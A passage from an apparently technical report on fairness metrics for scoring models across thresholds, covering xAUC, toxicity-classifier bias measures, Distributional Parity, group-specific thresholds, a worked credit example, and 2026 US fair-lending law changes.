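The first two rows are the within-group AUCs, which on their own suggest that the model is slightly more accurate for Black defendants. The last two are the xAUCs. A Black defendant who did not reoffend outscored a white violent reoffender only 60% of the time, not far from the 50% that random scores would give, while a white defendant who did not reoffend outscored a Black violent reoffender 81% of the time. The standard errors are about 0.02, so the gap of 0.21 is unlikely to be due to chance. A second type of model, trained to rank people rather than to estimate probabilities, gave almost the same xAUCs, 0.599 and 0.827.

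Kallus and Zhou also compared each racial group with people of all races who had the opposite outcome. The risk score rated Black people who did not reoffend as less risky than a random violent reoffender 70% of the time, compared with 78% for white people who did not reoffend. The difference was larger among violent reoffenders. The score rated a random person who did not reoffend as less risky than a Black violent reoffender 77% of the time, compared with 64% for a white violent reoffender. Kallus and Zhou conclude that much of the disparity comes from giving risky white defendants the benefit of the doubt.

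By the infra-marginality objection, an xAUC gap is not necessarily evidence of unfairness. When base rates differ, accurate scores tend to be higher in one group, and this alone can produce a gap. In the shifted example from Hardt and colleagues, the xAUCs are 0.998 and 0.5, although the score is the best available and means the same thing in both groups. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling the gap wrong assumes that innocent people of each race should face similar risks of misranking, whatever the rates of offending. They present xAUC as a way to diagnose problems. They also adjusted one group's COMPAS scores without changing their order, which leaves both within-group AUCs unchanged. The xAUCs became nearly equal, at 0.724 and 0.716, and the overall AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730.

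An xAUC gap of zero guarantees very little about decisions. Suppose group A's repayers tend to score higher than group B's, group A's defaulters tend to score lower than group B's by the same amount, and all four sets of scores have the same bell-shaped spread. The two xAUCs are then equal, but at every threshold the bank approves a larger share of repayers and a smaller share of defaulters in group A than in group B.

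Borkan and colleagues use similar comparisons in a set of five measures for models that score online comments for toxicity. A positive is a toxic comment. They compare comments that mention an identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim", with the rest of the data, which they call the background:

- Subgroup AUC is the ordinary AUC among comments that mention the identity.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) is the probability that a toxic background comment outscores a harmless comment that mentions the identity.
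- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) is the probability that a toxic comment that mentions the identity outscores a harmless background comment.
- The positive and negative average equality gaps compare toxic comments with toxic comments, and harmless with harmless. Each is ½ minus the probability that the background comment has the higher score.

With only two groups, BPSN and BNSP AUC are the two xAUCs. The three AUCs should ideally be 1. If they and the background's own AUC all equal 1, some threshold separates toxic from harmless comments perfectly for everyone, though other thresholds may still treat the groups differently. The equality gaps should ideally be 0, which means neither side is more likely to have the higher score.

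Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, using about 77,000 simple test sentences. In the first version, toxic background sentences scored higher than harmless sentences containing the word "homosexual" only 43% of the time. A later version, trained to reduce such bias, raised this BPSN AUC to 0.91. But the negative equality gap fell only from 0.50 to 0.45, which means a harmless sentence with the word still scored higher than a harmless background sentence about 95% of the time. This may cause few errors at a high threshold, but a moderator who lowers the threshold to catch more abuse could again flag harmless comments about gay people more often than other harmless comments.

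All five measures can also look good when the groups' scores differ. In one simulated case, the subgroup's scores are more spread out than the background's but have the same averages. The three AUCs are 1.0, and the two equality gaps are only 0.02 in size. Borkan and colleagues say that anyone who considers this difference a problem needs more sensitive measures, and warn that their measures do not imply the same results at all thresholds.

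### Equal areas and one fair threshold

Vogel and colleagues show what some AUC measures do guarantee about decisions. One fairness condition is that a random repayer is equally likely to outscore a random defaulter whichever group the repayer comes from. This is the same as requiring equal areas under two curves, one for each group, that plot the group's true positive rate against the false positive rate among *all* defaulters. If the areas are equal, neither curve can be above the other everywhere, and if both curves are continuous, they must meet somewhere between the two ends.

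The curves share a horizontal axis, so each position on it corresponds to the same threshold for both groups. Where the curves meet, the groups have equal true positive rates at that threshold. Equal areas guarantee only that equal opportunity holds at some threshold between the extremes; they don't show which one.

A positive average equality gap of zero also implies equal opportunity at some threshold, which Borkan and colleagues had proved separately. If defaulters from each group are equally likely to outscore a random repayer, false positive rates are equal at some threshold. Equal within-group AUCs imply less, because each ROC curve then uses its own group's defaulters for the horizontal axis. The curves still meet, but the groups may reach the meeting point at different thresholds, so the rates may not be equal at any shared threshold.

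Vogel and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented credit score. Most creditworthy people in the first group score above 0.8, but a few score very low. Creditworthy people in the second group never score below 0.5, and their scores are spread almost evenly between 0.6 and 1. Defaulters' scores have the same distribution in both groups. The first group's extra very high scores offset its very low ones, so creditworthy people from both groups are equally likely to outscore a defaulter, which satisfies the AUC condition.

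A bank that wants few defaults will choose a high threshold. At 0.85, it refuses 30% of creditworthy people in the first group and 60% in the second. The two rates are equal only at 0.72, where both are 20%. The guarantee is correct, but it applies at a threshold the bank won't use, because at 0.72 it would also lend to about 25% of the people who will default, which it may be unable to afford.

After training a model, a developer can look for its fair threshold on validation data. But the AUC condition does not control where that threshold falls, so forty models that all meet the condition could each have a different one. Vogel and colleagues therefore also train models with constraints at chosen points of the ROC curves.

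### Averaging the gap itself

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues avoid comparing areas under curves. They average the gap between groups over thresholds, and call the result Distributional Parity:

Distributional Parity = ∫₀¹ |*g*_A(*t*) − *g*_B(*t*)| d*t*.

Here *g* can be the selection rate, the true positive rate or the false positive rate, and *t* is a threshold that applies to both groups. Lower values are better. The absolute value prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling, so the average is zero only if the groups have equal rates at every threshold. None of the AUC measures guarantees this. Equalized odds requires the average to be zero for both the true and the false positive rate.

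When base rates differ, calibrated scores generally can't achieve a Distributional Parity of zero, so developers will usually compare values above zero. These are harder to interpret, partly because Distributional Parity depends on the scale of the scores.

In the example, the mean gap in selection rates is 12.5 percentage points. If a developer divides every score by 10, the bank can still make the same decisions by using a threshold of 0.07 instead of 0.7. But the scores now lie between 0 and 0.1, so at any threshold above 0.1 the bank approves nobody and the gap is zero. The mean gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1 therefore falls to 1.25 percentage points. By dividing the scores by a large enough number, a developer could meet any tolerance without changing who can get a loan.

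For selection rates, Distributional Parity shrinks when the scores are scaled down because it equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups' scores, which is measured in score units. If the scores in groups A and B are paired in order from lowest to highest, this distance is the average difference within the pairs, 0.125. Applying the same rescaling to both groups does not change the AUC measures or ABROCA.

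Hyperparameters can accidentally have an effect similar to dividing scores by 10, which nobody is likely to do just to pass a test and which would ruin calibration. Naive Bayes pushes scores towards 0 and 1, as Elkan observed, while other models may bunch them in the middle. Two configurations that rank everyone in the same order but space the scores differently allow the same decisions, yet can have different values of Distributional Parity. A search that minimizes it may therefore choose between them on spacing alone. Comparing well-calibrated models reduces this problem. Another remedy is to average the gap across overall approval rates from 0% to 100% instead of across scores, since rescaling does not change the gap at a given approval rate.

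*Is Your Model “MADD”?* proposes another measure of the distance between groups, which compares the densities of their scores and does not depend on how accurate the predictions are. Its tests on online-course data, which also included ABROCA, found that equal predictive performance does not guarantee equal model behaviour. The shifted-score example suggests the same result.

### The mean gap and the worst gap

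The gap at the threshold in use can be large even when the mean gap is small. In the example, the mean gap in selection rates is 12.5 points, but the gap is 25 points at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. For true positive rates, the mean gap is 14 points and the largest is 44, at a threshold of 0.75.

The mean limits how common large gaps can be. If the mean gap is 2 points, the gap can reach 20 points at no more than a tenth of thresholds. That would be reassuring if the bank drew its threshold at random, but it picks one to meet a business target, and that threshold may be among the tenth with large gaps.

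A limit on the worst gap follows if the groups' densities never differ by more than ε, as in Chen and Wu's bound. Suppose the gap in selection rates is largest at one threshold, where it is *G*. Moving the threshold by a distance *d* can reduce the gap by at most ε × *d*. A graph of the gap must therefore cover at least a triangle with height *G* and base 2*G* / ε, whose area is *G*² / ε. The mean gap cannot be smaller than this area, so

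worst gap ≤ √(ε × mean gap).

With ε = 1 and a mean gap of 12.5 points, the limit on the worst gap is 35 points, while the actual worst gap is 25 points. With ε = 2, a mean gap of 2 points allows a worst gap of 20 points.

Measuring the worst gap directly is simpler. Statisticians call the largest difference between two distributions over all thresholds the Kolmogorov distance, and Hardt and colleagues use a version of it to compare two scores within each group and outcome. If the worst gap is 5 points, the gap is at most 5 points wherever the bank sets its threshold. Rescaling the scores does not change its size. Dividing the scores in the example by 10 moves the worst gaps to thresholds of 0.025 and 0.075, but they are still 25 points.

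On a given set of validation data, the gap can change only at a score that someone actually has, so a developer can find the worst gap exactly by checking each distinct score. Checking a coarser grid gives a weaker result. Vogel and colleagues prove that if the gap is at most *e* at every tested point, it is nowhere more than

*e* + *d* × (*B* + *b*) / (2*b*).

For true positive rates, *d* is the largest change in one group's rate between neighbouring tested points, including the steps from 0% to the lowest tested rate and from the highest to 100%. The guarantee requires all score densities to lie between *b* and *B*. If *b* is 0.5, *B* is 2 and no tested gap exceeds 2 percentage points, a *d* of 5 points guarantees only that the gap is at most 14.5 points at every threshold. Reducing *d* to 1 point lowers this limit to 4.5 points. The guarantee fails if a density can fall to zero, so it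 doesn't cover the example, where group B has no scores below 0.25 or above 0.75.

The worst gap over all thresholds can be too strict a measure, because it may occur at a threshold no bank would use. If the bank knows that its threshold will stay between 0.6 and 0.8, only the worst gap in that range matters. The mean gap over that range is less useful, because it can be low even when the gap is large at some thresholds. Suppose one model has a gap of 3 points throughout the range, and another has a gap of 20 points over a tenth of it and none elsewhere. A search that minimizes the mean would select the second model, whose mean gap is 2 points, but only the first keeps the gap below 5 points across the range.

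A range of scores may not be comparable between models. A threshold of 0.7 might approve 30% of applicants under one configuration and 10% under another. A bank comparing forty configurations would do better to choose a range of approval rates, such as 30% to 50% of all applicants, and find the corresponding thresholds for each model before measuring its worst fairness gap.

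## What happens when the threshold is set after the model is chosen

Suppose the bank has narrowed its forty models to two. It tests them on 2,000 past applicants. Each group includes 500 people who repaid and 500 who defaulted. Both models spread the defaulters' scores evenly between 0 and 0.75 in both groups. They differ only in how they score the people who repaid.

| | Scores of repayers in group A | Scores of repayers in group B |
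|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Evenly between 0 and 1 | Evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Model 2 | Evenly between 0.1 and 1 | Evenly between 0 and 0.9 |

At a threshold of 0.5, each model approves half of the repayers and a third of the defaulters, so both have a precision of 60% and a recall of 50%. The bank keeps Model 1 because it is fairer, approving half of the repayers in each group, while Model 2 approves 56% in group A and 44% in group B.

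Then the risk department decides that at least 75% of approved applicants must repay. The bank picks the lowest threshold that meets this requirement, because a higher one would turn away more applicants who would repay. The table below also covers a bank that wants to grow and must approve at least 80% of the applicants who would repay. That bank uses the highest threshold that meets its requirement, to keep defaults down.

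| Requirement | Model | Threshold | Precision | Recall | True positive rate, A / B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default of 0.5) | 1 | 0.50 | 60% | 50% | 50% / 50% | 0 points |
| None (default of 0.5) | 2 | 0.50 | 60% | 50% | 56% / 44% | 11 points |
| Precision of 75% | 1 | 0.70 | 75% | 20% | 30% / 10% | 20 points |
| Precision of 75% | 2 | 0.67 | 75% | 31% | 36% / 25% | 11 points |
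| Recall of 80% | 1 | 0.30 | 57% | 80% | 70% / 90% | 20 points |
| Recall of 80% | 2 | 0.23 | 54% | 80% | 86% / 74% | 11 points |

At 75% precision, Model 2, which the bank rejected, is better on both measures. It approves 308 repayers, compared with 200 for Model 1, and its gap is little more than half as large. At 80% recall the choice is harder, because Model 1 is slightly more precise but now has a 20-point gap in favour of group B.

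Model 1 does badly at 75% precision because raising the threshold beyond 0.25 doesn't increase the share of group B's loans that are repaid. Everyone in the group who scores below 0.25 defaults, but at every score between 0.25 and 0.75, three in five applicants repay. Any further improvement has to come from group A, where everyone who scores above 0.75 repays. To bring overall precision to 75%, the bank refuses more than 90% of group B.

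Model 1 is still the fairer choice if the threshold moves only a little. Its gap is smaller than Model 2's at any threshold between 0.39 and 0.61, which covers precision requirements up to about 64% and recall requirements up to about 67%. The numbers are invented, so they can't show how often real hyperparameter searches go wrong this way.

### A binding requirement fixes the threshold

Once the bank has trained a model and decided to use one threshold for everyone, it only has to choose that threshold. Recall falls as the threshold rises, so a minimum recall sets an upper limit on the threshold, while a minimum precision usually sets a lower limit. A requirement is binding if it rules out the threshold the bank would otherwise have used. The bank then moves to the nearest threshold that meets the requirement and accepts the model's fairness gap at that threshold.

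If the requirements are loose, the bank can still choose from a range of thresholds. With a minimum precision of 60% and a minimum recall of 40%, it could set Model 1's threshold anywhere from 0.50 to about 0.57, and could choose 0.50 because the gap there is zero. If the requirements are too tight, no threshold will meet them. For example, neither model can reach 75% precision and 80% recall together.

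Limited capacity has the same effect as a precision requirement. *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) studies organisations that can act on only a fixed share of cases, such as a hospital with few intensive care beds. Its method finds the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of false negatives, false positives and the gap in true positive rates, then raises that threshold if it would select more people than the organisation can handle. With capacity for 25% of cases, the limit determined the threshold in 80.8% of 9,000 test configurations, and putting more weight on fairness had no effect in those configurations.

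The 80.8% depends heavily on the settings. The limit determined the threshold in 32% of cases when the weight on false negatives was 0.5, but in 98% when it was 2. With capacity for 40% of cases, the overall figure fell to 42%. The method also does not search for a fairer threshold above the capacity limit, although the organisation would have the capacity to use one.

When capacity fixes the threshold, the choice of model can still change the gap. On US census income data, Singh and colleagues found an average gap between men and women of 7 points for gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence. The gap was 9 points for logistic regression and 20 for a random forest. Gradient boosting also had the highest recall. These averages include some cases where capacity did not set the threshold, but they suggest that a developer who wants a small gap should compare the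 candidate models' gaps, measuring each at the threshold it will need.

### Measuring each model where it would be used

A developer who expects the threshold to move can choose between four procedures:

- recompute the required threshold for every candidate and measure fairness there;
- limit the worst gap over a plausible range of thresholds;
- select on a threshold-free metric;
- choose the model first and then give each group its own threshold.

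Recomputing the threshold is the most direct. Let *h* stand for one configuration of hyperparameters, and let *t*(*h*) be the lowest threshold at which its model reaches 75% precision on the validation data. The bank then solves

maximize recall(*h*, *t*(*h*)) over all configurations *h*,

subject to gap(*h*, *t*(*h*)) ≤ 12 percentage points.

The 12 points are the largest gap the bank will accept. Model 1 has a 20-point gap, so the bank would choose Model 2. If the bank accepted a gap of only 5 points, neither model would qualify. It would then know before deployment that it has to train more models, relax the precision requirement or tolerate a larger gap. The bank could also swap the two goals and minimize the gap subject to a minimum recall.

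None of this requires retraining. The developer needs each model's scores for the validation cases, and each case's outcome and group. For forty models and 10,000 applicants, that means storing 400,000 scores. A program sorts each model's scores from high to low and moves the threshold down the list, updating the counts of true and false positives in each group. If the risk department later asks for 80% precision, the developer can run the same program on the same scores, and a different model may be the best choice.

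Methods whose training loss includes the threshold are an exception. The training method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* penalizes unfair decisions at a threshold fixed in advance. The paper suggests taking this threshold from a deployment requirement, such as a cost matrix, or choosing it on validation data with a preliminary model trained without the fairness term. Retraining at different thresholds had little effect on the accuracy of the predicted probabilities in two of the paper's three data sets, but a larger effect in the third, COMPAS.

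A precision requirement is awkward for such a method because the threshold that gives 75% precision depends on the scores, which the fairness term changes. The developer would probably have to train a model, find its required threshold, retrain with that threshold and check whether the precision still holds, possibly several times for each configuration.

Recomputing the threshold guarantees that the chosen model meets both the business requirement and the fairness limit on the validation data, but only at that threshold. Because the developer uses the same data to choose the model and its threshold, both also need a final check on fresh data.

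### Ranges and averages

A bank that can't specify its requirement may still know roughly what share of applicants it will approve. Suppose it expects to approve between 15% and 45%. Over that range, the largest gap in true positive rates is 19 points for Model 1 and 11 points for Model 2, so a bank that minimizes the largest gap would choose Model 2.

Limiting the worst gap protects the bank at any threshold in the range, but it can rule out the best model for the threshold the bank eventually uses. If the threshold stays at 0.5, where both models approve 42% of applicants, choosing Model 2 creates an 11-point gap that Model 1 would have avoided. A wider range makes such avoidable gaps more likely. Vogel and colleagues warn that requiring equal score distributions, which gives parity at every threshold, will often ruin a model's ability to rank people.

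Selecting on a threshold-free metric avoids having to choose a range, but the metrics don't all favour the same model.

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rates at 0.5 | 0 points | 11 points | 1 |
| Gap at the threshold for 75% precision | 20 points | 11 points | 2 |
| Worst gap when approving 15% to 45% | 19 points | 11 points | 2 |
| Gap in within-group AUC | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1 |
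| ABROCA | 0.125 | 0.104 | 2 |
| Distributional Parity (true positive rates) | 12.5 points | 10 points | 2 |

Model 1 has the smaller AUC gap because its two ROC curves cross and the differences between them partly cancel. It also has the higher overall AUC, 0.646 against 0.635. A developer who used AUC to measure both accuracy and fairness would therefore prefer Model 1, even though it approves about a third fewer repayers than Model 2 at 75% precision. ABROCA and Distributional Parity favour Model 2, which is better at that precision, but neither metric shows that Model 1's gap there is 20 points.

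Threshold-free metrics are still cheap to compute, and they are useful for finding models that deserve a closer look.

### Does fairness at unused thresholds matter?

If the bank's threshold really will stay at 0.5, Model 1's gap at 0.7 won't affect any applicants. At 0.5, Model 1 approves 50% of group B's repayers and Model 2 only 44%, so rejecting Model 1 because of that gap would harm applicants in group B.

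This argument is sound as long as the threshold is fixed, but lenders often change their thresholds, as the FDIC's manual describes. A model that is fair only at a threshold of 0.5 may need replacing each time the threshold changes.

Some scores have no single threshold. A company that sells credit scores to hundreds of lenders doesn't choose their cut-offs, which may differ from lender to lender. A bank that sets interest rates by score band applies several cut-offs at once. Other users see the raw score. If a judge weighs a defendant's score of 7 out of 10 against other evidence, the developer can't identify one threshold to test, so the whole distribution of scores in each group matters.

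How much weight to give unused thresholds therefore depends on who controls the threshold and how easily they can change the model. A bank that has kept all forty models and their validation scores can repeat the selection whenever its requirement changes, so it loses little by measuring fairness only at the threshold it needs now. A company that sells one score to many customers can't repeat the selection this way, and should check the whole range of thresholds its customers are likely to use. A bank that needs months to approve a new model is closer to the company's position, because it may have to accept the old model's fairness gap in the meantime.

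### A separate threshold for each group

In the two-model example, the requirement leads to the gap only because everyone faces the same threshold. Hardt and colleagues instead take whatever score the existing training process produces and set a separate threshold for each group afterwards. The bank needs only past applicants' scores, groups and outcomes to find the thresholds, and each new applicant's score and group to apply them.

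The table shows the thresholds that give equal true positive rates and an overall precision of 75%.

| | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Recall in both groups | Recall with one shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 25% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 31% | 31% |

The gap disappears for both models. If the required precision changes, the bank can calculate two new thresholds and equalize the rates again without retraining, so this procedure handles a moving threshold more completely than any of the others. The choice of model still matters, because a bank that chose Model 1 for its fairness at 0.5 would approve 250 repayers instead of the 308 it could have approved with Model 2. When separate thresholds are available, the bank should choose the model that performs best after the adjustment, regardless of parity at 0.5.

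Equalized odds is harder to achieve because both groups must also have the same false positive rate. With one fixed threshold per group, this is possible only where the groups' ROC curves cross, and they may not cross anywhere useful. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomly assigning each applicant in a group to one of two thresholds. This lets the bank reach points below a group's ROC curve, so it can give the better-predicted group the same error rates as the other.

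The method has a theoretical justification. If the score is the best possible prediction, adjusting it afterwards gives the best decisions that any method could achieve under the same fairness criterion. For imperfect scores, Hardt and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds the best achievable by at most

2√2 × *d*,

when each error costs at most 1. Here *d* is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the rates that the actual score and the ideal score would give for the same group and outcome. If *d* is 0.02, the extra loss is at most about 0.06.

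Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether this works in practice. They trained 11,000 models on US census and medical survey data, covering 11 test scenarios. In each scenario, they trained 20 algorithms with 50 random choices of hyperparameters each. Some of the algorithms included a method for making models fairer, and the rest were ordinary.

Comparing these models directly would have been misleading, because a model could look better just by having more accurate scores or a larger gap between groups. Cruz and Hardt therefore first gave every model the group-specific thresholds that maximized its accuracy with no fairness constraint, a step they call unprocessing. They picked the most accurate model on validation data, then set new thresholds for that model at each permitted level of unfairness, measured by equalized odds. On test data,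 it was at least as accurate as every other model at every level.

Before the adjustment, the most accurate model for predicting income had a largest gap in true or false positive rates of about 38 points across four racial groups. With only the two largest groups, the gap was 16 points. In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method, which suggests that the method helped produce better scores.

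This is strong evidence that a developer who can use separate thresholds doesn't need to measure fairness while choosing hyperparameters. However, Cruz and Hardt tested data in tables, not images or text. They also maximized accuracy rather than recall at a required precision, and they acknowledge that theorists have constructed cases where adjusting a finished model is not the best approach. In the two-model example, overall accuracy at 0.5 doesn't distinguish the models, so a bank with a precision requirement should compare their recall at that precision.

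### What separate thresholds cost

Separate thresholds can reduce profit. In a study of credit scores, Hardt and colleagues compared each policy with the most profitable one, which sets each group's threshold where lending to that group breaks even. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds was expensive because the lender had to predict as poorly for every group as it did for the group that was hardest to predict.

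A drop in accuracy can overstate how much separate thresholds worsen a model's predictions. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that separate thresholds reduced accuracy in the worst-off subgroup by 13.3 points on average. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the shares of positives and negatives classified correctly, fell by only 3.2 points. The paper attributes much of the accuracy drop to moving the threshold, since the other methods in the comparison had kept their default thresholds.

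The documentation of Fairlearn, a Python library that includes the method, shows how randomizing can affect individuals. In its example, a model predicts which hospital patients will be readmitted, and the library adjusts the predictions to equalize odds across racial groups. The original model is best at ranking Asian patients. After the adjustment, the library ignores an Asian patient's score with a probability of 44.5%, and when it does, it predicts readmission with a probability of 51%. It ignores a white patient's score with a probability of only 7%. The documentation describes this as "leveling down", because it makes predictions worse for one group without making them better for another.

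Allowing a small gap can remove the need to randomize, as a gap of 5 points did in one of Cruz and Hardt's illustrations. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) also allows a tolerance when it sets separate thresholds for predicting whether patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction.

To use a separate threshold for each group, an organisation normally has to know each person's group when it decides. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) notes that an organisation may be able to apply different rules to different groups without recording group membership, because other information can reveal it. But deliberately using a stand-in for race raises much the same moral and legal questions as using race.

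### Is it fair to use different thresholds?

The moral dispute is partly about who should bear the cost of poor predictions. Under the separate thresholds for Model 1, everyone the bank approves in group A repays, but only 60% of those it approves in group B do. The bank accepts more defaults in group B because its model's scores don't separate the group's good and bad payers above 0.25. Hardt and colleagues think the bank should bear this cost because the bank, unlike the applicants, can pay for better data and a better model. With a single threshold, the bank has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group.

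Corbett-Davies and Goel defend the opposing view that people with the same risk should get the same decision. This principle doesn't always favour a shared threshold, as the two models show. In Model 1, a group A applicant who scores 0.70 has a 43% chance of repaying, while a group B applicant who scores 0.65 has a 60% chance. The separate thresholds approve only the second applicant, so the decisions follow the applicants' actual risk. The shared threshold of 0.70 held the groups to different standards because the same score meant a different chance of repaying in each group.

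That justification for separate thresholds doesn't apply to Model 2. Applicants from either group who score between 0.62 and 0.72 have a 45% chance of repaying, but with separate thresholds the bank approves those in group B and refuses those in group A. Compared with a shared threshold, about 28 more repayers in group B get a loan and about 28 fewer in group A. Someone who believes that equal risks deserve equal treatment will find this unfair, even though the bank's total lending and precision stay the same.

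Data on scores, groups and outcomes can't always show which description fits. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that no statistical test on such data can distinguish. In one, the score combines a fair measure, such as a driving record, with information that only reveals the person's group, such as the language they speak at home, so separate thresholds undo a kind of profiling. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which directly determines the chance of repayment and differs between the groups, so separate thresholds treat equally wealthy people differently. The bank therefore has to know what its score is based on. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option.

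### The law in late 2026

US law is clearest about hiring. The federal employment service once converted applicants' aptitude test scores into percentiles within their own racial group. Applying one cut-off to those percentiles is equivalent to applying a different cut-off to each group's original scores. *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter from the National Academies Press, recounts how the Departments of Labor and Justice disagreed about whether this was legal and fair. Congress ended the argument with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

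The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate against an applicant on the basis of race, sex, age and several other characteristics in any aspect of a credit transaction. Singh and colleagues argue that separate thresholds are disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) and therefore illegal in credit as well as hiring, so their method uses one threshold for everyone. Fairlearn's documentation says only that one might argue that separate thresholds are disparate treatment in the United States, or direct discrimination in the European Union, where those laws apply.

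The act has an exception for special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would otherwise probably be refused or get worse terms. Until 2026, a company could require participants in such a program to share a characteristic such as race, if the company followed a written plan and didn't use the program to evade the law. This was arguably the closest US credit law came to allowing a lower threshold for a disadvantaged group.

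The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer credit, has narrowed that exception. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published in April, adds prohibitions and conditions for programs run by companies. According to the law firm Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the rule prohibits or restricts targeting customers by race, sex or religion. In August, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer these programs, as Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

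The same rule affects banks that use a single threshold. Under it, the act does not authorize disparate-impact claims, which challenge a neutral policy for harming one group disproportionately without a legitimate justification. A threshold of 0.70 for everyone is a neutral policy, even if it approves 30% of repayers in one group and 10% in the other. Under the CFPB's reading, rejected applicants can't use the act to challenge that result unless the lender treated them differently because of their group. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

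The CFPB's rule took effect on July 21, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's guide, says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's interpretation. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act allows disparate-impact claims, though it has accepted them under other laws, including the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

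On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the changes. This was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, argues that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in new forms that involve AI. If the plaintiffs win, US lenders will again have a legal reason under the credit act to prefer Model 2 to Model 1 at 75% precision. The act would still ban treating applicants differently because of their race, so setting separate thresholds by race in ordinary lending would remain a serious legal risk for a US bank.

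## Experiments with methods that make scores fair over a range of thresholds

A bank that can't set a separate threshold for each group, and doesn't know which single threshold it will need, could try to build a score whose fairness depends less on the threshold. Researchers tested three ways of doing this between 2020 and 2022. Two papers from 2026 tested other fairness methods at many thresholds.

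| Method | What it does | When | Needs each new applicant's group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution penalty (Chen and Wu) | Pulls the groups' score distributions together | Training | No |
| Geometric repair (Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues) | Moves finished scores toward a common distribution | After training | Yes |
| ROC constraints (Vogel and colleagues) | Brings the groups' rates together at a few chosen points | Training | No |
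| Counterfactual averaging (*CAFP*) | Averages the scores a person would get as a member of each group | After training | No |
| SAFER (*Overcoming the Resolution Limit*) | Penalizes gaps at one threshold if they are too large to be chance | Training | No |

### Penalizing the distance between score distributions

Groups with the same distribution of scores have equal selection rates at every threshold. Chen and Wu therefore train a model to minimize

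prediction loss + η × distance between the groups' score distributions.

The weight η is a hyperparameter, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. Chen and Wu offer two ways to calculate the distance. The first uses histograms:

1. Divide the scores from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width.
2. Let each person add a little to every bin, with the largest amounts going to the bins nearest the person's score.
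3. Scale each group's bins so that they add up to 1.
4. For each bin, calculate (*a* − *b*) × log(*a* / *b*), where *a* and *b* are the two groups' shares in that bin, and add up the results.

Step 2 blurs the histogram because training by gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. In an ordinary histogram, a small change to the model usually leaves each person in the same bin and occasionally makes someone jump to the next one.

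Suppose there are only two bins, and group A has 30% of its members in the lower bin and 70% in the upper, while group B has 50% in each. The distance between the two distributions is 0.17. It would be zero if the shares matched.

The second way assumes that the model's raw scores, before it converts them to values between 0 and 1, follow a bell curve in each group. The distance then depends only on the two means and variances. If the groups have the same spread, it equals the square of the difference between their means, measured in standard deviations. Chen and Wu prefer this version because it is faster to calculate and performed similarly to the first. But it can miss differences in shape, since distributions with the same mean and variance can still differ.

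For demographic parity, the penalty compares everyone in group A with everyone in group B. For equalized odds, it compares the two groups' positives and negatives separately, then adds the two distances. Either way, the developer needs to know people's groups only during training.

Chen and Wu tested the penalty on the COMPAS data, using age, sex, prior offences and type of charge to predict whether Black and white defendants would reoffend. They trained logistic regressions and two kinds of support vector machine (SVM), a classifier based on the boundary that best separates two classes. The boundary is straight in a linear SVM and can curve in a kernel SVM. As they raised η from 0 to 5, the gaps at the default threshold fell from about 20 points to about 5, and accuracy fell by about 10 points.

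They then moved the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 without retraining. They compared their models with a method by Zafar and colleagues that constrains equalized odds during training, and chose η so that their models were about as accurate as that method's. The gap in the table is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Its range is the largest gap minus the smallest across thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

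| Classifier | Accuracy at 0.5 | Gap at 0.5 | Range of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no fairness term | 68.4% | 18.8 points | 12.3 points |
| Zafar and colleagues' method | 63.2% | 12.0 | 15.4 |
| Logistic regression, histogram penalty | 62.7% | 11.7 | 7.7 |
| Logistic regression, bell-curve penalty | 62.9% | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| Linear SVM, histogram penalty | 63.3% | 13.7 | 10.9 |
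| Linear SVM, bell-curve penalty | 63.0% | 12.9 | 6.2 |
| Kernel SVM, histogram penalty | 63.2% | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| Kernel SVM, bell-curve penalty | 62.9% | 9.6 | 4.0 |

The method of Zafar and colleagues made the model fairer at a threshold of 0.5, but its fairness was more sensitive to the threshold than that of a model with no fairness term. This is direct evidence for the problem the bank faces. A developer who compared the two models only at 0.5 would have seen that the gap was a third smaller, but not that it could change more when the threshold moved.

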